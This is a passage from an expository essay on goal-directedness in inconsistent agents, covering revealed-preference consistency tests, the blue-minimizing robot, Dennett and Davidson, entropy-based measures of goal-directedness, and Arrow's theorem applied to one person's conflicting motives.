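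An index of 1 means that a shopper's purchases contain no contradictions, including longer chains that lead from one basket through several others back to the start. Afriat proved in a 1967 paper that there is then a utility function that all of her purchases maximise. But this test may be easy to pass. Suppose a shopper with no preferences picks a point at random along each of Ruth's two budgets. She contradicts herself only if in both weeks she lands in the third of the range where she buys mostly the expensive good. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so she passes 89 percent of the time.

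The more budgets people face, the harder it is to pass a consistency test by luck. Since a 1987 paper by Stephen Bronars, economists have compared real people with simulated ones who choose at random. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) made this comparison with 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. Each participant faced 25 budgets and, for each one, divided money between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that both were equally likely to be chosen. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one budget to the next.

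The average index was 0.88, against about 0.66 for simulated random choosers, which puts the Dutch participants roughly two thirds of the way from random choice to perfect consistency. Scores varied a good deal, and younger and better educated people scored higher. An index one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes and education. Consistency may help people accumulate wealth, or some other trait, such as patience with fiddly financial problems, may contribute to both.

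Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, tested low-income Americans shortly before or shortly after payday. Being short of money made no difference to the quality of their choices in this task, which suggests that the measure doesn't just pick up passing worries. Two other studies give reasons to be careful with individual scores. Nitsch and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reliability of Individual Economic Rationality Measurements*, gave people such tests more than once and found that their scores did not repeat well. An average over a thousand people can still be trustworthy, but we can learn rather little about one person from her score. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, shows that one person can have less stable preferences than another and still get the higher score.

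The index also misses most of the inconsistencies described in this section. Participants usually make all their choices in one sitting and in one format, so they cannot plan to eat fruit and then choose chocolate, or give a price that conflicts with a choice. A shopper can get a perfect score even if the prices she would pay all depend on her social security number, and so can a smoker who buys a packet a day whatever it costs and has been trying to stop for ten years.

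## When behaviour counts as pursuing a goal

A smoker who buys a packet a day whatever the price is behaving consistently, but a habit would explain this as well as a goal would. The predictive claim depends on a different kind of consistency, in which behaviour keeps leading to the same sort of outcome when circumstances change. Ruth's pursuit of her evening classes clearly has this consistency, but the line between goals and routines is harder to draw.

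### Routines that look like goals

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a robot that rolls forward, scans its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser at any part of the picture where the blue value passes a threshold. Anyone watching would think it was trying to rid the world of blue things. But if a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot shoots the hologram on every visit and never the projector, although only destroying the projector would get rid of the blue. If someone fits a lens that inverts the colours, the robot does nothing to prevent it and then shoots yellow things.

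Alexander imagines adding a human-level intelligence to the robot and teaching it how holograms work. The robot's behaviour doesn't change, because the firing program doesn't use what the intelligence knows. One could still say the robot has a goal by describing that goal more carefully, perhaps as minimising whatever the camera registers as blue, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting, which means drawing a curve so wiggly that it passes through every known data point but fails to predict new ones. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

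In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai proposed a different robot that behaves in the same way. It pictures the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, dislikes blue cells, and always expects that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. This robot has a goal and a bad theory of the world. So an agent can repeatedly fail to reach an outcome because it has a false belief about how to get there. We can test for this by correcting the belief and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For example, a man who takes sugar pills for his back wants the pain to stop. If he changes treatment once his doctor has convinced him about the pills, the goal explains what he did before and after. Alexander's robot, by contrast, kept shooting even though it had all the facts about holograms.

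Animals can look just as mechanical. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares retell an observation by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. A Sphex wasp drags a dead cricket to the mouth of her burrow, leaves it there while she inspects the burrow, and comes out to fetch it. Forty times in a row, Fabre moved one wasp's cricket a few inches while she was inside, and each time she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again.

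The story is so well known that some philosophers call brittle routines "sphexish". Popular versions leave out that Fabre later tried the trick on another colony of the same species, where a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be strange if the two colonies differed greatly in intelligence. They suggest that the first wasps may have been fairly flexible, with something like an addiction in one very specific situation. If so, we can learn little about the wasp's other behaviour from the forty repetitions, just as we can learn little about Ruth's evening classes from her smoking.

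A thermostat is simpler than either wasp. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater for ever. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, argues that it doesn't want anything, because one physical rule covers everything it does. The switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. Adding that the thermostat "wants" 68 degrees doesn't unify the facts any further.

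Bennett thinks a goal is genuine only if it unites behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal after food may run, dig, swim or keep still, and it may be responding to a smell, a sound or a movement in the grass. These episodes have little in common except that in each the animal does what it thinks will get it food. An observer who knows this can predict that "it will go after that rabbit somehow", which no list of reflexes would allow. Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree, and he thinks it depends on which mechanisms exist, whether or not anyone has discovered them. If a chameleon catches flies through one simple link between the fly's position and the movement of the chameleon's tongue, then it never had the goal of catching flies, even before biologists found the link.

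This condition works for inconsistent agents because an observer can apply it to one group of actions at a time. Ruth phones colleges, swaps shifts and takes two buses across town. Whatever she does about cigarettes, these actions make sense together only as attempts to qualify.

### Urges, preferences and two imaginary buttons

Alexander later made a similar distinction within a single person, using himself as the example. He imagines being on a diet and feeling tempted by a cookie in front of him. He would have no wish to press a red button that teleported a cookie from the shop into his stomach, but he would without hesitation press a green button that removed his urge to eat cookies. If someone took the cookie away and distracted him until he forgot about it, he wouldn't be angry afterwards at having eaten one cookie fewer.

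Timmy, a boy who wants to be an astronaut, would react differently. He would press a button that made him an astronaut. He would avoid a button that removed his ambition, because without that ambition he would never become one. If someone distracted him and he missed the deadline for astronaut school, he would be furious. Alexander concludes that the ambition is a preference, because it survives changes of context, and that the temptation is only an urge.

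The idea behind this is sound, but the buttons test several things at once. A cookie that arrives in the stomach has no taste, so a man who refuses it may still want very much to eat cookies. The green button tests whether he approves of his desire, which has little to do with how steadily he pursues it. Ruth would press a green button for cigarettes tomorrow, yet she is better at getting round obstacles to smoking than obstacles to most of her resolutions. When the corner shop is shut, she walks to the petrol station, and when that is shut, she asks a stranger at the bus stop.

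An observer who wants to predict Ruth should therefore count cigarettes among her goals, even though she would like to be rid of the desire. But if the dieter eats cookies only when they are in front of him and never goes looking for them, "he eats any cookie he sees" predicts his behaviour as well as "he wants to eat cookies", and probably better.

### The rat and the infected ant

An agent can be flexible without consistently working toward one outcome. The essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* begins with a rat that has learned to take three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. The experimenter then puts the rat six steps away and sounds the note. If the rat has only learned a series of movements, it will take three steps and paw the air. If it walks all the way and presses the lever, an observer who credited it with a goal will have predicted its behaviour better than one who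 expected it to repeat its past movements.

The essay attributes two properties to such a rat. It has *internal coherence* because its parts work together towards one end within a given range of situations. It has *behavioural flexibility* to the extent that it still reaches the lever when obstacles are in the way. A cactus is coherent but not flexible. Its spines help it survive by keeping herbivores off, but it grows them even in a greenhouse. A system that pursued each of its aims skilfully but kept changing them would have flexibility without coherence.

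An ant infected with a certain parasite lacks internal coherence over a day. It forages and does other things that help it survive, but every night it climbs to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may swallow it and so complete the parasite's life cycle. No single goal explains both kinds of behaviour, so an observer who assumed one would predict the ant's behaviour badly.

Goals can still help predict what the ant will do. An observer who expects it to look after itself for part of the day and climb at night will do quite well. The climb might even count as pursuing a goal, if the ant looks for another blade when someone cuts down the first. The Amsterdam employees who ordered fruit a week ahead and then took chocolate are a little like this. Their choices suggest two goals, and an observer can often tell from the situation which one to expect. A model with two goals and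 a rule for switching between them is more complicated than a model with one, but it is still a model of goals. It stops being useful when the switching rule must be so detailed that it amounts to a list of everything the agent did.

### How much incoherence Dennett and Davidson allow

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used prediction as the test of whether something has goals. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer taking the *physical stance* works from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. An observer taking the *design stance* works from what it is built to do, as when she expects an alarm clock to ring at the time she set. An observer taking the *intentional stance* works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expects it to do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. People can predict that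 a chess program will take an undefended queen, even though few of them could trace its code. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail from the intentional stance has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them.

The intentional stance assumes that the agent is rational, and people often aren't. Dennett discusses a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter, and hands back 11 cents instead of 13. The intentional stance doesn't predict this mistake. To explain it, an observer has to move to the design stance and ask how the boy does subtraction. But the intentional stance does predict that the boy will try to give change, and that he will be embarrassed and find another two cents if the customer points out the error. So Dennett can allow a good deal of incoherence, as long as the attributed goals still predict more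 than the alternatives.

Donald Davidson set a condition that looks stricter. In essays from the 1970s, he argued that nobody can attribute a single belief or desire to a person without assuming that most of her attitudes fit together. For Ruth's boarding a train to show that she wants to see her mother, she must believe that the train goes to her mother's town, have no more pressing errand there, and so on. If no coherent set of beliefs and desires made sense of her actions, an interpreter would have no grounds for attributing even one to her.

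Davidson compared attributing preferences to measuring length. If one rod seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would conclude that something had gone wrong with the measuring, not that the rods had peculiar lengths. He thought the same about preferences, and doubted that anyone could say what would prove that a person held circular preferences at a single moment rather than having changed her mind.

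Davidson accepted that people are irrational. He borrowed an example from Freud, in which a man moves a fallen branch off a park path and throws it into a hedge. On the way home he worries that it may stick out and hurt someone, so he gets off his tram and goes back to put it where it was, although he thinks on balance that it isn't worth the trouble. We can recognise this as irrational only because we understand nearly everything else about him, including why he moved the branch and why the trip was a nuisance. Davidson suggested that such a mind has partly separate compartments, each fairly coherent.

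Both philosophers would therefore credit Ruth with goals. They might disagree about a woman with severe dementia who can no longer follow a conversation but walks to the piano every afternoon, going around any furniture in her way. Dennett could credit her with the goal of playing the piano because it predicts her behaviour well enough. Davidson would want to know what else she believes and wants, and too little of that may remain for him to say whether she has the goal. He never specified how much coherence is enough, so his view leaves many cases between hers and Ruth's unsettled.

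It also carries a risk for anyone who studies inconsistency, because an interpreter who must assume coherence to understand a person will tend to find it. She can't then use that finding as evidence that the person's desires were coherent. Dennett's test is less exposed to this risk because its predictions can turn out to be false.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Dennett's test leaves open what goes on inside the agent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, describes two possibilities. In a *clean* agent, the goal sits in what he calls a slot, separate from the knowledge and reasoning used to pursue it. If the goal in the slot were replaced, the agent would pursue the new one just as competently. In a *messy* agent, goal-directed behaviour emerges from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb triggered by particular situations, and it is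 hard to separate the goals from the beliefs and skills. Carlsmith admits that he isn't fully clear about the distinction, since even the cleanest reasoning consists of small steps that don't individually pursue a goal.

He connects messiness with being "sphex-ish", or running on fixed routines like the wasp in the familiar story. He regards this as a spectrum and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People are extremely flexible. Someone who hears a task described will often do a decent job at the first attempt, even if she has never done anything like it, and a creature that ran only on fixed routines couldn't do that. But people also spend much of their lives close to autopilot. They don't want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and they follow rules such as "honesty is the best policy" without calculating whether honesty serves their goals each time.

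Carlsmith sees the autopilot as useful as well as a defect. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons out every trade, because instincts are quick, but the same instincts would mislead her if she moved to cryptocurrencies. Any mind with limited time and energy is under pressure both to cope with many environments, which favours explicit reasoning, and to be fast in one environment, which favours habits. He therefore expects even somewhat superhuman AI systems to stay sphex-ish to some extent.

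Messy agents can still be predicted, but their messiness changes what an observer can infer from their goals. Carlsmith imagines two people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Fred loves the work for its own sake. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights campaigner who wants the wages to give to animal charities. Fred will probably do the job better, even though they are equally strong and clever, because Bob's distress keeps getting in his way. An observer who thought of people as clean agents would expect them to do equally well, and one who knew only that Bob had decided to work hard would overestimate how many animals he puts into cages.

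### Does every behaviour maximise something?

All of these tests assume that some behaviour does not count as pursuing a goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that utility functions cannot draw this line on their own. Take any policy, however odd. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the agent's next action, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

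An agent perfectly maximises a utility function that scores 1 at every step for what the agent actually does and less for any other behaviour. This is true even of a robot that only twitches. Shah wanted to show that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem cannot by itself establish that an intelligent machine will pursue goals, because a machine can fit the theorem without pursuing any.

Even people with circular preferences maximise utility in Shah's sense, so his construction also leaves no way to describe anyone as inconsistent. When Ruth ranks the flat, the course and the holiday in a circle, no utility function over those three outcomes fits her preferences. But Shah's function scores whole histories, including the choices she makes along the way. It can give a point for taking the flat when the alternative was the course, and another for taking the holiday when the alternative was the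 flat.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make the point about goals in general, noting that one can credit a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° with the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give an even simpler example, a utility function that assigns every outcome the same value. Whatever an agent does is then optimal, so the description rules nothing out and never makes a false prediction.

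Ronny Fernandez replied to Shah in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepted the argument but thought it missed the connection between utility and goals, which he argued depends on whether a utility function is an efficient way to predict the system. One program could predict the twitching robot by printing "it twitches again" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out what every possible movement would cause, and pick the movement that scores highest under a function that rewards exactly the twitches the robot makes. The second program is far longer and predicts no better. But a human playing against a chess program can predict its moves better by asking what she would do if she wanted to win than by computing the code by hand.

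This is why only simple utility functions are useful for predicting behaviour. Nobody can write down Shah's function without already knowing what the agent will do in every situation. "Fewer blue things is better" is short, applies to rooms the robot has never entered, and could easily be wrong, as it is when the hologram appears. Shah largely agrees about simple functions. He expects an agent that explicitly represents its utility function to behave as if it has goals most of the time, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

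In his reply to Fernandez, he points out that many of his relatives treat their laptops as though they had intentions, which may really be the best model available to someone with no technical knowledge. He asks whether they should therefore worry that their laptops will take over the world. Fernandez's essay contains a partial answer, because it distinguishes two kinds of efficiency. One is how much effort a particular person needs to make a prediction, which depends on what she knows. The other is the length of the shortest program that predicts the behaviour, which doesn't depend on what anyone knows. It does depend on the programming language, but switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount. There is no general method for finding the shortest program, so in practice an observer has to compare the models she can think of and see which best predicts behaviour she hasn't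 yet seen.

Jørgensen and colleagues exclude trivial cases in another way, by calling something a non-trivial agent only if it responds rationally to a utility function and its policy would also change under some change in how the rest of the system works. If an electrician mistakenly wired a thermostat to an air conditioner, the thermostat would fail the second condition because it would keep closing its switch as the room got colder. Ruth, in the same room, would meet that condition because she would notice and turn the air conditioner off. But their definition requires a rational response in every context, and under their usual standard that means the best possible response. Anyone who sometimes falls short of it would not qualify. For people, a measure that allows for degrees is more useful.

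### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's test into such a measure. In its example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or the right end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is. Suppose it runs towards the cheese 80 percent of the time and the other way the rest of the time.

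1. Choose a candidate goal. Here the utility function gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. For every level of success that is possible, find the policy that reaches this level but is otherwise as random as it can be. *Entropy* is a measure of randomness, hence the name of the method. This step avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does, and it allows for incompetent mice as well as perfect ones.
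3. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the mouse actually does. To score a prediction, take the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to each action, and average it over the mouse's behaviour.
4. Subtract the score of a predictor that gives every action the same probability.

In symbols, if $\pi$ is the mouse's policy, $\pi^*$ one of the policies from step 2, and $n$ the number of available actions, the goal-directedness for a single decision is

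$$\max_{\pi^*} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi^*(\text{action} \mid \text{situation}) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

For this mouse, the best predictor is the one that expects it to run towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A coin-toss predictor scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference is 0.19, measured in *nats*, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The same calculation gives these results for other mice:

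| How often the mouse runs towards the cheese | Goal-directedness (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The score falls quickly as the mouse becomes less reliable. When the mouse runs the right way 80 percent of the time, the score is little more than a quarter of the maximum. But the evidence adds up over repeated choices. If the mouse runs the right way in 8 trials out of 10, the goal model makes that record about 7 times as probable as coin-tossing does. For 40 trials out of 50, the record is about 15,000 times as probable. So a person who follows a goal only somewhat more often than chance can show a clear direction over ten years, even though it is hard to see in any single week.

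The bottom row is correct, because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable from the cheese's location as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues say that anyone who dislikes this result can give a negative score to agents that do worse than chance. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and it shouldn't, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. An agent always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect, so Ruth cannot count as pursuing sunny weather.

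If the observer doesn't know the goal, she can try a whole class of utility functions and take the highest score. But if those functions can depend on the agent's own actions, Shah's problem returns, and every agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer look only at effects, such as where the cheese ends up. For the same reason, they think measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it writes would reveal little.

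The blue-minimizing robot shows a weakness in the measure. In ordinary rooms its shots leave fewer blue things, so it would score well for the goal of minimizing blue, and its score would fall only after someone brought in holograms. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure covers only the situations in which the observer applies it. Two nearly identical policies can even get very different scores if their first actions differ and lead them into different surroundings. The researchers suggest that deliberately changing the circumstances, as Alexander did with the hologram, might separate true goals from accidental ones.

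They also hope that researchers will learn to read goals from the inner workings of a neural network. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that very different internal states can produce the same goal. The evidence is fairly weak, because they looked only at raw settings, and a better method of reading them might succeed.

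### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue more generally that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their easier examples to answer puts the mouse in a grid without any cheese, where wandering about is as good a way to get cheese as any other. They object that the definition then makes the mouse directed towards cheese whatever it does. But the measure gives it a score of zero, as they concede in a footnote, adding that zero is also the highest score possible there. That seems right, since nothing a mouse does in such a grid could show whether it wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues similarly describe the score as a measure of evidence, so a low score need not mean there is no goal.

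Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. Any description of a goal leaves something open, and adding a detail produces a slightly different goal that may fit the behaviour equally well. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may or may not run for cheese that it could only eat tomorrow. An experimenter can settle many of these questions by swapping the cheese for olives or locking it away until the next day, but there will always be more descriptions than she can test.

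An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows that the measure can give a higher score to a goal that is more specific than the one the agent was rewarded for. In a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, they rewarded an agent for reaching a goal area, which they gradually enlarged from one square to four. The agent behaved optimally throughout, but its score for reaching the area fell as the area grew, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. When they searched over many possible goals instead, the score stayed high. The agent had always gone to the nearest squares of the area, so it appeared strongly directed towards those squares, although the reward was the same for all of them.

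They also prove that the measure cannot always distinguish means from ends. If an agent's choices affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome. For example, if Ruth's studying can affect her salary only by getting her qualified, she will score at least as high for qualifying as for earning the salary, even if she cares only about the money. This does little harm to the predictive claim, but it is a serious problem for the identification claim.

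Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a model fits a system, not any property of the system itself. Abel and colleagues reach a related conclusion by a different argument. They argue that to decide whether something is an agent, we first have to choose where it ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as causing its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices a *reference frame* and regard them as arbitrary.

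The physical analogy suggests a less sceptical reading. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or to the platform, but once we choose one, the speed is fixed. Similarly, two observers who agree on the mouse, the cheese and the range of situations will calculate the same score. They can also test their choice of frame, because some frames lead to better predictions than others. Rajcic and Søgaard do not reject such measures, but they ask researchers to be open about the assumptions and to use the measures only where the assumptions hold. They doubt, for example, that the assumptions hold where agents react to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, one that runs the wrong way may be bluffing, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

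Where an observer draws the boundary of an agent can decide whether they find a particular goal. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss a common two-part design in reinforcement learning. The *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the *actor* picks the actions that the critic rates most highly. Neither part aims at the reward, because the critic aims only at accurate predictions and the actor only at high ratings. Yet an observer who treats the two as a single agent can predict its behaviour by assuming that it wants the reward.

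## How conflicting motives can produce one direction of action

An actor and a critic can together steer towards a reward that neither has as its own goal, because the design connects them in the right way. Something also has to connect a person's conflicting motives if they are to produce one direction of action. The argument from steering to goals depends on the results consistently favouring the same kinds of outcome when people settle conflicts among their motives. Whether they do depends heavily on how people settle those conflicts, as one of Ruth's evenings can show.

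### One evening, settled four ways

Ruth has a free Thursday. She could go for a run, write an overdue assignment for her accountancy course, or meet her friends at the pub. Three motives bear on the choice, and the table shows how well each option satisfies them on a scale from 0 to 3. (The pub gets a point for work because a friend there sometimes helps with her coursework.)

| | Run | Write | Pub |
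|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Work | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Company | 1 | 0 | 3 |

One way for Ruth to decide is to weight her motives and add up the weighted scores. Suppose that at lunchtime health has a weight of 0.5, work 0.3 and company 0.2. Running then scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.7, writing scores 1.4 and the pub 0.9. Her motives still conflict, but she has a complete ranking with no cycles, and she will choose running regardless of the order in which she thinks of the options.

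By seven o'clock she is tired, her friends are texting, and the weights have become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The pub now scores 2.1, writing 1.0 and running 0.9, so her ranking has reversed. If the weights shift like this every day, an observer can still predict what she will plan and what she will do. If they shift at random, her evenings will show little direction, even though she maximises a utility function at every moment.

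Suppose instead that she compares the options two at a time and picks whichever is better by more of her motives. Running beats writing on health and company, writing beats the pub on health and work, and the pub beats running on work and company. Her preferences therefore form a circle, and she ends up with whichever option she considers last. If she starts by comparing running with writing, running wins and then loses to the pub. If she starts with writing and the pub, writing wins and then loses to running. If her friends keep suggesting alternatives, she could keep changing her plans all evening.

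A more cautious rule is to change plans only if the new option is at least as good by every motive. This rule doesn't rank the three options, since switching from any one to another would be worse by at least one motive. If Ruth is sitting in the depot canteen, which scores 0 on every motive, she will take the first option that occurs to her and then won't switch to either of the others.

She could also always put one motive first. If that motive is health, she runs every Thursday and considers work and company only when two options are equally healthy.

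With the same scores, Ruth goes for a run, does whatever she thought of last, or does whatever she thought of first. Her behaviour may be predictable in each case, because an observer who knows when her friends text can work out where she will end up. But if she counts motives, the direction of her evenings depends on the order of the suggestions and hardly at all on what she wants.

### Arrow's theorem within one person

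According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that majority voting produces the same circle when three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. The professor with three meeting places had these rankings on different days, while Ruth's three motives produce them all at once.

Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, proved something much more general. He asked whether any procedure could combine several people's rankings of three or more options into one while meeting a few modest conditions. Applied to Ruth's motives instead of to voters, the conditions are these:

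- The procedure works whatever the rankings happen to be.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If one option is better by every motive, it comes out ahead.
- How two options compare depends only on how each motive ranks those two.
- No single motive always prevails.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets them all. Counting motives produces circles, and letting health decide breaks the last condition. A points system breaks the fourth. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, running, writing and the pub get 3 points each. Suppose that Ruth's back starts to hurt when she sits at her desk, so writing drops from second to last place in the health ranking. The pub now has 4 points, running 3 and writing 2. The pub has moved ahead of running, although no motive ranks those two any differently from before.

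Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questioned economists' usual assumption that the individual is an easier case than the group. On that view, as he describes it, a person's choices accurately reflect her underlying values, and the axioms of rational choice let us measure those values. But if several conflicting motives underlie her choices, they first have to yield a single set of values, and Arrow's theorem applies to that step as much as to an election.

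The mathematician Kenneth May had already taken the theorem in this direction. In an experiment he published in 1954, 62 students chose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. May arranged these qualities as in Ruth's table, so that always picking the partner who was better on two of the three would lead to a circle. Seventeen students chose in a circle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, May concluded that we should expect circular preferences when criteria "pull in different directions". Yet the other 45 students avoided the circle, even though the experiment seems ideal for producing one, so most of them probably weren't choosing by counting qualities.

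The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that Arrow's first condition makes little sense inside one person. An electoral system has to cope with every combination of rankings because voters can change their minds, but a moral value such as honesty can rank two acts in only one way. Hurley was writing about moral values, though, and motives are more changeable. Hunger ranks a sandwich and a nap differently before and after lunch. Her objection also doesn't remove Ruth's circle on Thursday, because the circle arises from a single set of rankings.

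The theorem does not apply to the weighted sum, because the sum uses more information than rankings contain. It includes how much better running is for Ruth's health and how that benefit compares with an evening's company. The economist Amartya Sen showed that without this comparison the theorem still applies, even if the sizes of the gaps within each motive are known. Suppose the scores for company ran from 0 to 12 instead of 0 to 3, with the gaps in the same proportion. With the lunchtime weights, the pub would score 2.7 and running 2.3, so Ruth would go to the pub. If nothing about her determines how much company is worth relative to health, the sum is arbitrary.

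Grading options as "good", "acceptable" or "poor" is another way to avoid Arrow's result. Ranking options by their middle grade satisfies suitably reworded versions of all Arrow's conditions, and in a 2012 interview Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left this possibility out. The method still requires "good" to mean roughly the same for each motive. It also wouldn't settle Ruth's choice in the canteen, since all three options have a middle score of 1.

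### Whether the brain has a common scale

Arrow left strength of preference out of his framework because he saw no sense in adding one person's satisfaction to another's. One person's motives might be easier to compare with each other. In *The Root of All Value* (2012), the neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher combined 13 brain-imaging studies and found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, tracked how much people valued different kinds of reward. They concluded that the brain converts these values to a common scale, much as economists had assumed on theoretical grounds.

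Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv dispute this in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021). They accept that the activity of many neurons rises and falls with value, but deny that this shows the brain uses values to choose. The brain could learn directly which action to take in which situation, without working out what each option is worth. Ruth might have learned to put on her running shoes when she gets home on a Thursday.

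Ruth's behaviour could have a direction whether or not her brain computes a number for each option. If she reliably runs when she could have gone to the pub, she favours health either way. Even a common scale wouldn't guarantee a stable direction, because the relative weights of her motives may change between lunch and seven o'clock. The dispute matters more to anyone who hopes to find her utility function by scanning her brain, since on Hayden and Niv's view her brain may not contain one.

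### Incomplete preferences as a committee with vetoes

The rule that Ruth switches only when no motive loses by it looks like a recipe for paralysis, but it has a well-developed theory. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, ask what remains of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem if a person's preferences between gambles can be incomplete. Provided that the other standard axioms hold, along with a technical condition on the set of prizes, they prove that a set of utility functions replaces the single one. If $\mathcal{U}$ is that set, the person finds gamble $p$ at least as good as gamble $q$ exactly when

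$$\mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in } \mathcal{U}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p[u]$ is the expected utility of $p$ according to the function $u$. In effect, the utility functions form a committee in which every member has a veto.

This explains why a small improvement often doesn't settle a hard choice, as with the two flats and the £5 off the rent. Suppose Ruth could walk to the pub instead of taking the bus, which raises the pub's health score from 0 to 1. Walking there is better than taking the bus, because it is better for health and no worse for anything else. But it is still neither better nor worse than running or writing.

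The committee can also prefer a gamble to a certain option when it prefers none of the gamble's outcomes to that option. Suppose Ruth could stay in and tidy the flat, which scores 1 for every motive. Running, writing and the pub each score 0 for at least one motive, so none of them beats tidying on every motive. But if she draws lots among the three, the expected score is 4/3 each for health, work and company. She should therefore prefer drawing lots to tidying, even though whichever activity she draws will score worse than tidying for at least one motive. To benefit, she has to stick with the result or take the three activities in turn over several weeks.

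On AI forums, *Why Not Subagents?* recounts a related argument that one of its authors, John Wentworth, had made four years earlier, in 2019. Imagine an agent that keeps an anchovy pizza when offered mushroom, and keeps a mushroom pizza when offered anchovy. No utility function over toppings describes it, yet nobody can lead it round in circles and take its money. Wentworth argued that one can regard any agent with incomplete preferences that nobody can exploit in this way as a committee of utility maximisers. He had financial markets in mind, in which a trade goes through only if everyone involved agrees to it. (He now thinks that such a committee is under pressure to complete its preferences, because its members could all gain by making deals.)

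Neither argument shows that a person with incomplete preferences contains several smaller agents. Dubra and colleagues prove that the set of utility functions is unique only in a certain sense, and different committees can produce the same preferences. For example, adding a fourth utility function that averages health and work would not change Ruth's preferences, because any option that is at least as good for both is also at least as good on average. An observer therefore can't tell from her preferences whether the committee has three members or four, let alone whether anything in her head corresponds to them.

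A machine can misread incomplete preferences just as an experimenter can. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that if someone has to choose between options she can't compare, she will appear less than fully rational to a machine that assumes she can compare them. AI companies often force this kind of choice by asking people which of two chatbot answers is better without letting them say they can't compare the two.

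The difficulty that Arrow found remains even when rankings are incomplete. Constanze Binder's article *Plural identities and preference formation* considers a person whose identities, such as parent and employee, each leave some options unranked. Under slightly modified versions of Arrow's conditions, one identity's ranking determines the person's overall ranking, and the options it leaves unranked stay unranked for the person.

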